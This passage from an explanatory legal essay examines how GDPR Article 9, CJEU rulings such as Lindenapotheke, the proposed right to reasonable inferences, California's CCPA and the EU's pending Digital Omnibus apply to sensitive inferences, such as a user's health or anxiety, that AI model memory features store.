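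The CJEU held that these details were health data because they linked a medicine and its uses to an identifiable person. It was enough that the medicine was intended for the customer "with a certain degree of probability". If the customer was buying it for an identifiable relative, the order could reveal the relative's health instead. The prohibition applied whether or not the information was correct, and whether or not the pharmacy wanted to learn about its customers' health. The court also held that EU law allows national rules that let competitors sue over such breaches, so one AI company might be able to challenge another's memory feature in a country with similar rules.

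These judgments don't settle how weak a clue can be and still count as special-category data. Kosinski and colleagues used Likes for pages such as *Desperate Housewives* to rank men by how likely they were to be gay. If any data that improve a guess about a sensitive trait count, Article 9 covers most people's Likes, shopping records and chat histories, and companies need explicit consent or another exception to handle almost any of them.

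There are two reasons to expect courts to stop short of that. Most readers could draw a sensitive conclusion from a partner's name or a medicine on their own, whereas a Like for a television series supports one only when a model combines it with many other Likes. The uncertainty in the pharmacy case was also about who would take the medicine, not whether the medicine related to health. On the other hand, the court's test is whether data are "capable of revealing" a sensitive fact through collation or deduction. The court has set no minimum probability, and combining weak clues is a form of collation.

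Writing the guess down removes much of this uncertainty. The entry "User is probably gay" attributes a sexual orientation to an identifiable person, whatever the legal status of the chats behind it. Accuracy doesn't matter under Article 9, so the company could not defend the entry by showing that the model had guessed wrong.

### The three entries under Article 9

| Entry | Special-category data? | What could change the answer |
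|---|---|---|
| "User takes an antidepressant" | Yes, health data | Very little, since even a false entry counts |
| "User wants to improve his energy levels" | Probably not by itself | Other entries that point to an illness, such as a blood test for anaemia |
| "User has a fear of failure" | Probably not | A diagnosis, treatment or other evidence of a mental health condition |

The entry about energy is the hardest to classify. Many healthy people would like more energy, so the entry alone is weak evidence about the user's health. But if a memory system combines it with a note about iron tablets and a question about dizziness, the three may reveal a condition that isn't stated in any of them.

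A recorded fear of failing at work is probably ordinary personal data under the GDPR, not health data. The GDPR's definition of health data includes mental health, so someone could argue that it covers such a fear. But most people who fear failing at work are not ill, and treating every fear or sadness as health data would turn much ordinary conversation into medical information. Article 9 therefore does not cover many intimate entries, which is why Dash and colleagues counted psychological memories separately.

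The categories can be a poor match for a user's concerns. If an assistant records "User wants to leave her husband", Article 9 probably covers the entry under the reasoning of the Lithuanian case, because a woman's marriage to a man suggests her sexual orientation. Her wish to leave him doesn't affect the classification, though she has far more reason to hide it. Article 9 might not cover the entry if it said "User wants to leave a marriage".

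An entry outside Article 9 still has some protection. A company that relies on its legitimate interests must weigh them against the user's interests, which should count for more the more intimate the entry is. But the company makes the first assessment, and the user may have to complain to a regulator to challenge it. With special-category data, the company must find an exception before it starts processing the data.

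Whether the user stated the fact also affects consent. In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU described explicit consent as agreement to particular uses that the company has explained accurately and clearly. A user who asks whether an antidepressant is safe with alcohol has disclosed health information, but hasn't agreed to have it stored for later conversations. A user who says "Remember that I take an antidepressant" comes much closer to explicit consent. Valid consent to an unexpected inference is harder to obtain, because the company would have to explain in advance what kinds of conclusion the assistant might draw. A memory feature that is on by default is unlikely to meet the standard of explicit consent for health data.

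The Article 20 right to take data to another service also depends on how the company got the data. It covers data that the person "provided". Regulators interpret this to include records of the person's activity but not conclusions the company draws from the data. Ruth could therefore ask to move her messages to another assistant in a reusable format, but not the entry about her anxiety. She would still have a right to see that entry under Article 15.

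### The case for a right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study law and ethics at Oxford, argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that data protection law focuses too much on the data companies collect and too little on what they infer from it. They wrote that people have fewer effective rights over inferences, even though inferences often determine how companies treat people. *Nowak* illustrates the problem, since a person can see an assessment without being able to show that it is unreasonable.

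They proposed a new right for high-risk inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify and play a part in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain

- why the underlying data are an acceptable basis for it
- why it is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

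The person could then challenge an inference that failed these tests.

For the entry about Ruth's anxiety, the company would have to explain why a request for a sick-leave email is a fair basis for judging her mental state, and why an assistant that writes emails needs that conclusion. It would also have to provide evidence that such conclusions are usually right, which the studies of personality prediction suggest would be hard. The proposal would cover a fear of failure or a personality score too, because the test depends on what the inference could do to someone rather than on whether it belongs to a listed category.

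One objection is that existing law already does much of this. Article 5 of the GDPR requires processing to be fair, data to be accurate and companies to collect no more than they need. Since Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote, the CJEU has also confirmed that Article 9 covers sensitive facts that someone has to deduce. This weakens the case for a new right over inferences about health or sexuality. But it offers little protection against intimate inferences outside Article 9, and Article 5's general principles leave companies and regulators to decide case by case what is fair.

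A rule meant to protect privacy could also lead a company to collect more sensitive data, because it would need users' questionnaire scores or clinical records to show that its inferences about anxiety are reliable. The company could limit this by testing on a sample of volunteers, as Shaikh and colleagues did, though the results would apply only to similar people.

Companies may also object that explaining their methods would expose trade secrets, a conflict that Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss. With language models, an assistant can draw new kinds of conclusion in every conversation, and nobody can approve each one beforehand. A company could instead justify types of inference, for example by permitting conclusions about writing style and prohibiting those about mental health. The proposal's main weakness when applied to assistant memory is its narrow scope. Many entries affect only the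 tone of a reply or the choice of a restaurant, which few people would call an important decision, so a user would usually have to show that the entry itself invades privacy.

### California's rule on inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, "psychological trends", behaviour, attitudes or abilities. A stored entry about a fear of failure closely fits this definition, so there is no need to rely on cases about exam scripts.

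In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that people who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see the inferences it generated itself. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm, but if it withholds an inference as a trade secret, it must show that the inference is one. California law now also gives people a right to correct inaccurate information.

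The protection is narrower than the definition suggests. An inference counts under this part of the law only if the business uses it to create a profile, so a guess an assistant makes for one reply and then discards may not qualify. The right to deletion covers information the business collected "from the consumer", which arguably excludes conclusions the business reached itself. Ruth could see the entry about her anxiety and dispute its accuracy, but if it were accurate, she might have no right to have it deleted.

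California also has a separate list of sensitive personal information, which includes health, religion and sexual orientation but not psychological traits in general. People can tell a business to limit its use of this information, but only if the business processes it to infer characteristics about them. The CJEU took the opposite approach in *Lindenapotheke*, where it made no difference what the pharmacy was trying to learn. California law recognizes a fear of failure more clearly than European law does, but neither puts it in the most protected category.

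### Pending changes to EU law

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Member state governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the amendments cannot become law until Parliament and the governments agree on a text.

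The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that it would no longer always cover pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments rejected this and kept the existing definition. They do want new pseudonymisation rules that would make it easier to train AI, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' joint position. Keeping the definition would mean that opinions and inferences about users in an assistant's memory remain personal data.

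The governments also support a new article that would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that AI companies already rely on this basis for training, although its legality is disputed. Because the new article covers operating a system as well as training it, a company could try to use it to justify memory. A user's fear of failure would then be among the easiest entries to justify, since Article 9 probably doesn't cover it.

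People would keep a right to object. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Digital Regulation*, warns that employers would struggle to honour an unconditional right once chatbots are as common at work as email. Employers could not, it says, keep one employee's data out of everyone else's conversations. Memory raises the same problem, because a company can switch off memory for a user who objects, but that person may still appear in the memories an assistant keeps for colleagues and relatives.

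The proposal also adds an exception to Article 9. According to a Council of the EU paper, it would apply when a company developing or operating AI does not aim to process special-category data but some remains anyway. The company would have to put appropriate safeguards in place. During the negotiations, the Council's presidency suggested limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing, as another Council paper records. In a joint opinion adopted in February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities also asked for the exception's scope to be clearer, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

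The explanation attached to the proposal refers to sensitive data left in training sets or retained in a model that doesn't need them. An entry saying that a user takes an antidepressant would be hard to call residual, even if the company never set out to collect health data, because the assistant saves it for use in later answers. A company might have a better case for an unwanted health detail that a filter missed, especially if it deleted the detail on finding it.

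Under *Lindenapotheke*, a company that stores health information can't defend itself by saying it didn't mean to. The new exception would make the company's aim relevant for AI systems, so regulators would have to decide the purpose of a memory feature that saves whatever seems useful.
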